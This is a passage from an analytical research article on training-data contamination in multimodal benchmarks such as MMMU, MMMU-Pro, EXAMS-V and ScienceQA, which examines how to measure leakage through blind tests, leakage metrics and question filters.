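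Varied sources are still useful for comparing models. Suppose two developers collect their data independently and each has a 30% chance of including any given source. If the benchmark has one source, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one model was trained on all of it and the other on none. With thirty sources, the difference between the shares of the benchmark that leaked into each model's training data has a standard deviation of only 12 percentage points. Variety does not help if one developer collects more data than the other, because the chance of including a given source then differs between the models.

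If the sources have different probabilities of leaking, the expected share that leaks is the average of those probabilities. Builders can lower it by choosing sources that are less likely to leak, but not by adding more sources of the same kind. Adding a popular homework site to a benchmark drawn from a little-known textbook makes the benchmark more varied but raises the expected share that leaks.

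### Why sources leak together

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this model. A single web crawl takes in many homework sites at once, and a PDF corpus takes in many textbooks. A developer who has one of them is likely to have others. If ρ is the correlation between any two sources' leaks, the standard deviation becomes

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

If ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, for example, thirty sources give a standard deviation of 0.33, about the same as two independent sources. Adding more sources would never bring it below 0.32. If ρ is 1, so that all sources leak or none do, thirty sources are no better than one.

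*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contamination of MMLU, a text-only benchmark of 57 subjects, partly to the breadth of models' training data. For MMMU, the most direct evidence is Anthropic's finding, described earlier, that many of MMMU-Pro's images were in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. The collection protocol had not kept these images out. The advice to annotators was meant to keep the answers from appearing with them, and the finding doesn't show that they did.

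MMMU covers 183 subfields, but its questions could come from far fewer sources, since one large homework site could supply questions in both accounting and anatomy. The protocol does not list the source among the fields for each question, although the team must have kept the URLs to check for duplicates. Publishing the URLs would let other researchers count the sources and test whether models do better on questions from the most widely copied ones.

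### Copyright limits the choice of sources

Yue and colleagues told annotators to avoid websites that prohibit copying or redistribution. This is sensible for a benchmark they meant to publish, but it probably raises the risk of contamination. If a website lets a benchmark builder copy its questions, other websites can repost them and dataset builders can include them with less legal risk.

Restricted material is not necessarily safer from contamination. NZQA's *Level 3 Chinese 2023* (2023), an exam paper from New Zealand's qualifications authority, forbids reproduction without prior permission, yet the PDF is on the open web. A benchmark builder who follows MMMU's rule has to leave the paper out, which protects the builder from a copyright complaint, but a crawler can still download it and developers can train on it.

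Public access to a question does not imply permission to copy it. *EXAMS-V* (Das, Hristov and colleagues, 2024) states under "Copyright and Licensing" that all its exam questions come from public sources, which means that crawlers could also reach them.

### Other ways to source questions

Other benchmark builders have relied on official exams, competition problems or newly generated questions. *M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) uses official exam questions in nine languages, and Das and colleagues cropped their questions from exam PDFs. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests language models on mathematics, partly with olympiad problems from the internet. *Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses newly generated questions about figures in medical articles.

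| Work | Source of questions | What the builders claim | Checks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Textbooks, online resources, some new questions | Questions need college-level knowledge and reasoning | Duplicates within the benchmark, format, difficulty |
| Zhang and colleagues | Official exams | Exams demand a wider range of abilities than other tests | Encrypted download |
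| Das and colleagues | Official exam PDFs | Models must read and reason over text and figures together | Sample checked for clarity, a single correct answer and other faults |
| *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* | Partly olympiad problems from the internet | Problems remain challenging despite possible exposure | Observation of answers given without reasoning |
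| Gong and colleagues | New questions about published medical figures | Questions are clinically authentic and difficult | Medical review, difficulty for three models |

The checks in the last column can establish that the questions are clear, correct or hard, but none of them compares the questions with a training corpus. The designs still differ in which material they leave exposed to contamination.

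### Exam papers

*M3Exam* (2023) has 12,317 questions, about 23% of which need an image. According to its download page, the archive is encrypted to stop some automatic crawlers, and the password is at the bottom of the same page. Encryption is a reasonable defence against programs that copy files without reading instructions, but it no longer protects the questions once somebody uploads the unpacked files elsewhere, and it has no effect on copies of the original exams.

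Each M3Exam question is also labelled with the year of its exam. Researchers can use such dates to compare questions from before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with later ones. Since M3Exam dates from 2023, all its questions are older than the cutoffs of current models, but a newer exam collection with the same labels would allow this comparison.

EXAMS-V has 20,932 questions in 11 languages. Das and colleagues turned each page of an exam PDF into an image and drew a box around every question, so that the model receives the question, the options and any figure as a single picture. They wanted to test reading and reasoning together, but the format also makes copies of the questions harder to find in training data, because image hashes handle crops poorly and a text search works only if the developer first extracts the words from the picture. A model that trained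 on the text of a question could still recall it after reading the picture.

Most of that text was not new. EXAMS-V extends EXAMS, a text dataset published in 2020. Das and colleagues went back to the PDFs that the EXAMS questions came from, and added new material for English and Chinese. In the other nine languages, EXAMS-V has 14,659 questions without visual content, and presumably many of these had already circulated as plain text for years. The 5,086 questions with visual content are less likely to have circulated this way because EXAMS left such questions out, although their exam papers were public.

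The quality check covered 50 randomly chosen questions in each of seven languages. Reviewers looked for unclear images, unclear wording, questions without exactly one correct option, and other faults. They found three problems among the 350 questions. In one English question, the answer was visible in the picture, a shortcut that only a human reader could be expected to find. The reviewers could not tell whether a model had trained on the exam papers.

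New tests also reuse exam questions collected for earlier ones. According to *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the first edition of a public competition in multimodal reasoning was based on EXAMS-V. A model trained on EXAMS-V could therefore have had an advantage in that competition too.

### Do more countries and languages help?

Recent exam benchmarks emphasize variety. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) covers many languages, and 55% of its questions need an image, a larger share than in M3Exam or EXAMS-V. *EuraGovExam* (2026) draws on civil service exams from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the European Union, in 17 professional fields. Exams from several countries may be less likely to leak into training data together than several American textbooks, because they are on different websites and a developer may collect much more text in some languages than in others.

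A low score in a less common language doesn't show that the questions weren't in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that 2023 models, including GPT-4, struggled with languages that have little training text and with those in non-Latin scripts. Scarce training text makes a leak less likely, but it also makes the model worse at the language.

EXAMS-V includes parallel questions in Croatian, Serbian and Italian, because Croatia sets the same exams in all three languages. On these questions, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 62.6% in Croatian and 62.1% in Italian but only 40.4% in Serbian. Das and colleagues point to the Cyrillic script of the Serbian papers, though the model might also have seen the Croatian and Italian versions before. Another of their results supports the script explanation. When they gave GPT-4 captions of the images and text extracted by a separate program, it scored 80.5%,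 76.6% and 75.3% in the three languages. If GPT-4V had done better in Croatian and Italian because it had seen those versions, GPT-4 should have shown a similar gap, assuming that the two models had seen much the same exams.

The small gap that remains is hard to interpret. A model competent in the subject would do about equally well in all three languages, and so would one that had memorized the exam in one language and could apply the answers in the others. Das and colleagues accounted for this risk within their own dataset by dividing the Croatian, Serbian and Italian questions into training and test sets in parallel. Otherwise, a developer could train a model on a Croatian question and then test it on the Serbian translation.

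### Competition problems

Competition problems suit benchmarks because they are hard and have definite answers. OlympiadBench and MathVision, for example, use competition problems with figures. But solutions to well-known problems tend to circulate with them, so separating these questions from their answers is particularly difficult.

*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* reports possible contamination in its text-only olympiad problems. A small Llama model could give correct answers without any visible reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that it had been trained on some of the questions. They kept the problems because they had no robust way to decontaminate the set, and argued that the set was still challenging because most models scored poorly.

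Neither observation shows how much contamination there is. Some competition answers are small whole numbers, which a model may guess. A low average score shows that models have not memorized the whole set, but a model that solves only a few problems may have memorized most of them.

The researchers' other defence suits their purpose better. They mainly want to know whether a model can solve the same problem in different languages, so recalling one version would not make the model look consistent. This works as long as the model has seen the problem in only one language or cannot carry the answer over to another, but famous olympiad problems exist in many languages.

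### New questions about published images

Med-CMR builds its questions from templates rather than copying existing ones. Gong and colleagues collected figures and captions from case reports and research articles in journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote 10 to 20 question templates for each of seven categories, such as finding small objects or predicting how a disease will develop. For each image, the language model GPT-5-mini chose a template and took the correct answer from the caption.

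For each question, three models each suggested four wrong options, and three human annotators chose the best four of the twelve. Reviewers discarded 8% of the generated material, and licensed physicians checked the final questions. The benchmark has 20,653 questions, each with its own image.

This process should make it unlikely that the exact wording was in any model's training data before Med-CMR was published, but it doesn't protect the image or the answer. Taking the correct answer from the published caption makes it more reliable, but it also means that a model trained on the article may have seen the image and the answer together, as with the encyclopedia caption for the heart drawing. This risk is realistic because medical articles are common training material for VLMs.

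Rewriting protects a benchmark better if the new question requires a step that the caption does not contain. Gong and colleagues wanted their templates to require several steps of diagnostic reasoning. But GPT-5-mini had to extract the correct answer from the caption, so the answer was already published, even if the reasoning steps were not.

The team also removed every question that three VLMs of about seven billion parameters all answered correctly. This would catch some remembered items, but only those that all three models remembered, and it would also remove genuinely easy questions. GPT-5 scored highest, with 57.8% on the multiple-choice questions, but the filter gives little evidence of whether GPT-5 remembered any of them, because its training data may include different articles. Two of the three models used for filtering are also among the 18 that Gong and colleagues tested, and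 removing questions these two had answered correctly puts them at a disadvantage in the rankings.

MMMU-Pro filters its questions with a text-only model to find those that a model can answer without the image, whatever the reason.

### Questions written from scratch

Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, some of which include images, specifically for the benchmark. Of all these designs, writing new questions gives the strongest initial protection, because training data collected before a question was written cannot contain it. This follows from the dates alone, without a search of the training data.

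The guarantee covers only the parts that are new. An expert who writes a question about an existing micrograph may choose one that is already online with a caption, which leaves the same gap as in Med-CMR. An expert may also adapt a familiar textbook problem, perhaps without remembering where it came from. Making a new drawing for each question avoids the first problem, but few teams would have time to do this for thousands of items. Once the questions are published, later models may be trained on them, so some builders keep part of their questions private.

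MMMU could have allowed a direct test of how much copying questions inflates scores, because its annotators wrote some questions and copied others under the same protocol. If the new questions had been labelled, researchers could compare a model's accuracy on the two groups within each subject and level of difficulty. Consistently higher accuracy on the copied questions would suggest inflated scores. But Yue and colleagues do not report how many questions were new, and their protocol has no field that marks them.

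## What does a correct answer given without the image show?

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers. In the simplest method, the blind test, researchers give the model the question and its options without the image and count the correct answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested 22 language models this way and used the results to build the MMStar benchmark. Google's GeminiPro did best of the 22 on MMMU, scoring 42.9%, about twice the 22.1% expected from random choice.

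When a model answers correctly without the image, something else is leading it to the answer. This could be memory of the question, knowledge of the subject or a shortcut, and only memory would be a sign of contamination.

### Three explanations for one score

The heart question is easy to interpret because its options are only the letters on the drawing. A model that reliably answers "C" without the image has probably seen the item before.

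A correct answer given without the image often has more than one possible explanation. Yue and colleagues give two examples from MMMU that a text-only Llama model answered correctly. One question asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, an American farmers' organization that a figure in a cartoon represents. Llama chose "Western farmers", which follows from the history without the cartoon. The other asks for the five labelled stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama chose the option that lists the stages in their natural order, and its output included a note that it could not see the figure. Knowledge of biology and a guess that the illustrator labelled the stages in sequence would produce that answer. Llama's training text may also have included either question, and the answers would look the same if it had.

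A simple model shows why the score can't settle the matter. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions and knows enough to answer a share k of the rest. On the others it picks an option and is right with probability g. Its blind score is

B = m + (1 − m)[k + (1 − k)g].

With four options and no shortcuts, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25. A model that gets a third of the answers from memory and guesses the rest scores 50% on average. It scores the same if that third comes from knowledge instead. A model with neither memory nor knowledge also averages 50% if shortcuts always let it rule out two of the four options.

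Human judgement can help narrow down why a model answers correctly without the image. Huang and colleagues examined how many questions don't need their image, and found 43.08% in ScienceQA, 5.37% in MathVista and 2.97% in MMMU. A high score without images is therefore unsurprising on ScienceQA. On MMMU, such questions are too rare to explain much of GeminiPro's 20-point lead over random choice when it answers without images.

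Estimates of how many questions can be answered without the image depend heavily on the judge. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to judge whether a person could answer MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. The model marked 854 of 3,414 examples, a quarter, as answerable, even though MMMU-Pro's builders had already filtered out many questions that don't need the image.

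### Comparing a VLM with its own backbone

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate leakage by testing the language backbone too. For a given VLM and benchmark, let S_v be the VLM's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the backbone before any image-text training. They define

multimodal gain = S_v − S_wv

multimodal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t).

The backbone already has the knowledge and language skills from text pretraining. If the VLM answers more questions correctly without the image than its backbone does, the difference must come from the multimodal training that followed. Chen and colleagues attribute it to leaked test questions.

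Sphinx-X-MoE, a VLM built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without them. Mixtral itself scored 25.7%. The gain from images is 1.2 points, or about eleven of the 900 validation questions. The leakage, which is the difference between Sphinx's score without images and Mixtral's score, is 17.9 points. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Sphinx hardly used the images and owed much of its score to questions it had seen in training.

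The backbone's score is the weak point in this calculation. Chen and colleagues gave Mixtral no worked examples when measuring leakage, and without them a language model may refuse to answer a question about a missing picture or reply in a format the scoring program can't read. Both count as wrong answers. In a separate run with two worked examples in the prompt to reduce these failures, Mixtral scored 35.1%. Using that score lowers the leakage on MMMU from 17.9 to 8.5 points.

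The same recalculation is possible for all six benchmarks in their comparison, which include the general VLM tests MMBench and SEED-Bench.

| Benchmark | Sphinx without images | Mixtral, no examples | Mixtral, two examples | Published leakage | Leakage with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 43.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| MMBench | 20.5 | 8.6 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 3.2 |
| ScienceQA | 68.4 | 57.2 | 66.3 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
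| AI2D | 61.1 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 39.9 | 13.5 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| MathVista | 28.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Average | 43.7 | 29.5 | 38.7 | 14.1 | 4.9 |

About two thirds of the average leakage disappears. Like Mixtral, Qwen1.5-72B does better with examples. It scored 21.4% on MMMU without them, slightly below random choice, and 42.4% with them. The examples may do more than fix the format, since they also show the model what the questions are like. Sphinx received none, so giving it and Mixtral the same prompt would be a fairer comparison.

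The remaining 8.5 points on MMMU are too many to be due to chance, since the difference between two such scores on 900 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the errors are independent. But image-text training also teaches a model facts from captions and gives it practice at multiple-choice questions, so these points could still come from knowledge or shortcuts.

Setting negative values to zero causes a smaller problem. GeminiPro-Vision scored 39.4% on MMMU without images, below its backbone's 42.9%, so its leakage counts as zero. If a VLM and its backbone were equally accurate without images, random error would put the VLM ahead about half the time, and only those differences would count as leakage. If the difference between their scores had a standard error of σ, the average measured leakage would be σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, even though nothing had leaked. Here that is roughly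 0.9 points.

The backbone can also be contaminated when leakage is zero. If its pretraining text included a test question and answer, both S_t and S_wv rise and their difference stays the same. Blind tests of the backbone itself, which Song and colleagues also ran, are better for finding text-only contamination.

Multimodal gain can also hide contamination. Suppose a model remembers that the answer was "C" when it sees the heart drawing, but not when it reads the wording alone. It answers correctly only with the image, so the metric counts its memory as visual ability. Chen and colleagues attribute the high average gain on MMBench (50.1 points) to an overlap between the benchmark's subject matter and the models' training data.

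### Using blind answers to filter a benchmark

Benchmark builders can remove questions that models answer correctly without the image, even if they don't know why the models got them right. For MMStar, Chen and colleagues started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks in the table and gave them to eight language models without the images. They kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 that depended on the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty.

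This filter removes many sound questions by chance. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least three will be right on 32% of the questions. The filter also makes it harder to check whether the remaining questions need their images. Chen and colleagues took the near-random scores of language models on MMStar as evidence that they do. But the eight filter models had mostly failed these questions already, so they were bound to score low, and all eight fell below the random-choice level of 24.6%. Scores from models that took no part in the filtering are better evidence. Vicuna-7B scored 24.7%, and the highest score of any language model was 26.4%, so the conclusion seems right.

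For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues had four text-only models answer every question ten times. The models had to choose an option even if their output noted that the image was missing. The researchers then removed every question that at least three of the four models each answered correctly more than five times.

Luck matters much less with this filter. A model that guesses afresh each time passes about 2% of four-option questions, and three models would almost never pass the same question. If each model instead always picks the same arbitrary option for a given question, the filter would remove about 5% of the questions by chance. However, the filter keeps any question that only one or two models can reliably answer without the image.

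Yue and colleagues then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each subject. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten and discarded another 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images. For a second version, annotators displayed each of the final 1,730 questions on a screen and took a screenshot or photo, so a model has to read the question from the picture. The overall score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions.

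### Why lower scores on MMMU-Pro do not measure contamination

All the VLMs that Yue and colleagues tested scored lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU's validation set, with drops ranging from 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.9 for VILA-1.5-40B. The intermediate results for GPT-4o suggest that these drops don't measure how much of the MMMU score came from contamination.

| Version | GPT-4o's score | Change |
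|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1 | – |
| MMMU-Pro questions with four options | 64.7 | −4.4 |
| The same questions with up to ten options | 54.0 | −10.7 |
| The same questions as screenshots | 49.7 | −4.3 |

Only the 4.4 points come from the change of questions. Across all 22 models, this part of the drop ranges from 1.6 to 9.2 points. An uncontaminated model would also lose points here, because the filter removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, and these tend to be easy.

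Adding options lowers the score partly because guesses are less likely to be right. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest correctly at a rate c, it scores k + (1 − k)c. Random choice gives a c of 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten. GPT-4o's four-option score then implies a k of 53% and a score of 59.0% with ten options. Less successful guessing would account for 5.7 points of the 10.7-point drop. The other five may come from more tempting wrong answers or from disrupted recall of the original options.

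The screenshots mainly test reading. VILA-1.5-40B scored 35.9% with ten options but 14.1% on the screenshots, which is close to random choice. It most likely could not read the questions, which is why its overall drop was the largest.

To connect any of these drops with contamination, researchers would need to know how far the score falls for a model that has certainly never trained on MMMU. Contamination could also go undetected, because a model that has memorized the wording of the correct answer can still find it among ten options, and the procedure doesn't prevent the model from remembering the image.

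### Models that describe images they never received

Refusals made the blind scores of some 2024 models too low. Newer models often answer as if they had seen the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro even gave the number on a Texas license plate. Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage.

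They then ran blind tests on six benchmarks with four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro). They left out the image without telling the model, and kept instructions such as "Answer the following multiple-choice question based on the microscopy image." The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about videos, and three medical or biological sets, including VQA-RAD. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

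mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The medical benchmarks were at the top of this range.

This ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because it ignores chance. Suppose a model scores 50% without images and 80% with them on four-option questions. Its mirage score is 62.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so without images the model keeps only 25 of its 55 points above chance, or 45%. The distortion is greater for yes/no questions, like those from VQA-RAD. A model that guesses at random without the image and scores 75% with it has a mirage score of 67%, although without the image it keeps none of its 25 points above chance.

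Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to make this correction for three benchmarks. The last column below subtracts 25% for MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options, and 20% for the other two, which have five.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73% | 57% |
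| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares are still large, and they would be larger for MMMU-Pro if the team used its ten-option version (about 56% for GPT-5.1). They also vary a good deal between models. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and kept the smallest share without them. Its figures for MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA contradict the paper's statement that every model got more of its accuracy without images than from adding them. The statement may rest on a different run.

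Two other experiments in *Mirage* provide more direct evidence about memory. In one, Gemini-3-Pro answered MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions more accurately without images when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have learned the structure of these datasets, and some leaked test questions, from the web. This is plausible, but the model could also infer from the name "MicroVQA" that the questions involve microscopy. Repeating the experiment with an invented name that gives the same hint would separate the two explanations.

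In the other experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested this way. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They conclude that a model uses hidden patterns when it answers as if an image were there and stops using them when it is openly guessing. The new prompt also told the model to write out its reason, which may have affected the result. Either way, a blind score depends on the wording of the prompt, and filters that openly ask for a guess may leave in questions that a model can answer without the image under normal test conditions.

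Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may ignore vision and answer from the text, or it may build a false picture internally and answer from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only the prompt "What is the answer?":

Prior Harnessing Index = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

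For Ovis2.5-2B, a small VLM, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, MMMU-Pro's text typically made the correct answer 3.3 times as probable, while VQA-RAD's text made it less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis. The index can't identify contamination, because a question's text can raise the probability of the correct answer either by giving clues to it or because the model remembers the question.

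### How much a model can learn from the text of a test

To make shortcuts easier to separate from memory, researchers can train a model on some of a benchmark's questions and test it on others. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model released about nine months before the benchmark, on 100,000 questions from the public training set without the images. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

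The model had not trained on the test questions, so it must have learned patterns common to the training and test questions. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 examples, which makes the comparison with them unfair. But the result shows that a high ReXVQA score does not prove that a model can read an X-ray, even if no test questions have leaked.

Most VLM benchmarks have no training split, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide the test itself into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers of four parts and test it on the fifth, holding out each part in turn. They then compare the model's score with its score before this training. Anything Qwen2-7B remembers or knows from pretraining should raise both scores, so the gain reflects patterns in the test.

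The table gives the results from the revised version of the paper. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-7B's score is the average probability it assigns to the correct option, while GPT-4o's is accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
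| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, and CV-Bench tests basic visual skills such as judging depth. Both use questions generated from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object 60 times out of 64, while bookcases are never the closer object in 42 questions. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Qwen2-7B initially scored about the same on MMStar as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

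Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing useful on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's success comes mostly from pretrained knowledge. Their result is good evidence against simple shortcuts, but it isn't conclusive, because Qwen2-7B did gain 5.4 points in ordinary accuracy and a stronger model might find patterns that it missed.

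The result doesn't rule out memorization. GPT-4o would have acquired both its knowledge and any memory of MMMU questions during pretraining, and training Qwen2-7B on other MMMU questions would not reveal that memory. Brown and colleagues also found that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language backbone. This fits their explanation, because larger models know more, but larger models also tend to memorize more. Their experiment makes shortcuts a less likely explanation, but other methods are needed to distinguish knowledge from memorization.

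### What a blind filter removes

Asadi and colleagues' remedy for mirages, B-Clean, goes further than the filters for MMStar and MMMU-Pro. It first gives the questions, without their images, to every model being compared. It then removes each question that any of the models answered correctly and compares them on the rest. Applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, it cut MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MicroVQA from 1,042 to 240.

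Again, many of these removals must be due to luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right 58% of the time. The filter also keeps questions whose text points the models to a wrong option. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA but only 15.4% on the cleaned version, below the 20% expected from guessing. Poor image understanding is unlikely to explain such a low score. The cleaned set probably contains many of these misleading questions, and perhaps some with wrong answer keys.

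Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on a cleaned set are only relative, and emphasize that cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Those changes are small. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 with 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions.

Brown and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing their filter with random removal. On VSI-Bench, they used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to predict from the text. For a VLM trained on similar questions, this widened the difference between scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same share at random left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions that their method rated most predictable had no more effect than removing 100 at random. B-Clean has no such comparison, so it is unclear how much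 of its effect comes from removing compromised questions.

Averaging over many attempts also reduces the role of luck. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five small current models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each, without the images. The average score was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. They then removed the 40.7% of questions with an average score above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Two further filters removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model could answer with the image. After all three filters, 15.7% of MMMU remained.

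Between the full and filtered sets, the scores of the 27 models that Yuan and colleagues compared fell by 20.3% on average, but the models' order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Questions that don't need the image may therefore be less harmful for comparing models than expected from their number. They matter more when somebody takes the score itself as a measure of a model's visual ability.

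None of these filters records why it removed a question. *LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of answer leakage, questions that can be answered from their text alone and questions that the model has seen in training, but removes both with the same text-only check. This is enough to clean a benchmark, but the number of removed questions is not a contamination rate, because it also includes questions of the first kind.

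Human labels could make the removals more informative. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, warn that blind answers reflect the strengths of the models a researcher chooses. To check their own method, which also analyses the content of each item, they had people label 1,000 items each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench as answerable from the text alone, from the image alone, or only from both together. If models reliably answer a question blind but people with the right expertise need the image, knowledge is a less likely explanation. Such questions would be a good place to start looking for leaked items.

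MMEvalPro, by Huang and colleagues, adds two questions to each original question and gives the model credit only if it answers all three correctly. One added question tests whether the model can see the relevant part of the image, and the other tests whether it knows the relevant fact. For a geometry problem about two intersecting angle bisectors, the added questions ask how many triangles the figure contains and how the two angles are related. Without images, GPT-4o's score on the ScienceQA questions fell from 67.62% to 10.30% under this rule. Remembering the original answer is no longer enough to get credit, at least until the added questions enter training data too. The method still doesn't show whether the model remembered the original question.

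### What a blind filter misses

A benchmark can be contaminated even if models score poorly on it without the images. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark modelled on MMMU, reports that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 45.15% to 20.43% when the images were removed. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the images lowered accuracy on the basic version of each question by 34 to 61 points. These drops are good evidence that the questions require their images, but they don't show whether the images were in the training data.

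If a model trained on a revision website that gave the heart question and the answer "C" as plain text, a blind test has a good chance of exposing the contamination. If it trained on the drawing together with the solution, it may recall the answer only when shown the drawing. This is especially likely when many textbooks use the same wording with different drawings and different answers. The model then fails without the image, because the wording alone doesn't identify the version, but recalls the answer when the image is included, and the question passes the filter as a sound test of vision. Training on the drawing with its caption, or on the question without its answer, may also give a model an advantage that appears only when the image is present.

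A filter's results also depend on when its models were trained. A question that Yue and colleagues' four models failed in 2024 may since have entered the training data of newer models, along with its answer. GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models answered 45% to 50% of MMMU-Pro correctly without the images, although the benchmark excludes the questions that text-only models most often answered correctly. The newer models may have broader knowledge than their predecessors, or their training data may have included the questions, and repeating the blind test won't show which.

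## How do scores and behaviour change when a model is trained on the test?

Researchers can test a contamination detector properly by deliberately training an open model on test questions. They then know which questions the model has seen and can check whether the detector distinguishes it from a clean copy. Song and colleagues used a small amount of test data, and Park and colleagues mostly used much larger amounts.

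### A small dose of ScienceQA

Song and colleagues first retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B to get a clean version. They then repeated the training with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions added near the start, in the middle or near the end of the instruction-tuning data. The test questions made up 0.2% of that data, which has about 665,000 items.

They tested each version twice, once with the answer options in their original order and once with the options shuffled so that the right answer always moved to a different letter. They assumed that a model that has memorized a question also remembers the order of its options, and does worse when that order changes. The last row of the table shows the training-split run from the first section.

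| Questions added to the tuning data | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 61.5 | +0.1 |
| 1,340 test questions, early | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 |
| 1,340 test questions, middle | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 |
| 1,340 test questions, late | 70.2 | 66.9 | −3.3 |
| 2,000 training-split questions | 64.3 | 63.8 | −0.5 |

Training on the test questions raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average. Training-split questions alone added 2.9 points, so some of the gain came from practice with ScienceQA's style and subjects. The other six points or so came from having seen the test itself. After a single pass, the model still got about 30% of the questions wrong, having corrected only about a quarter of its errors.

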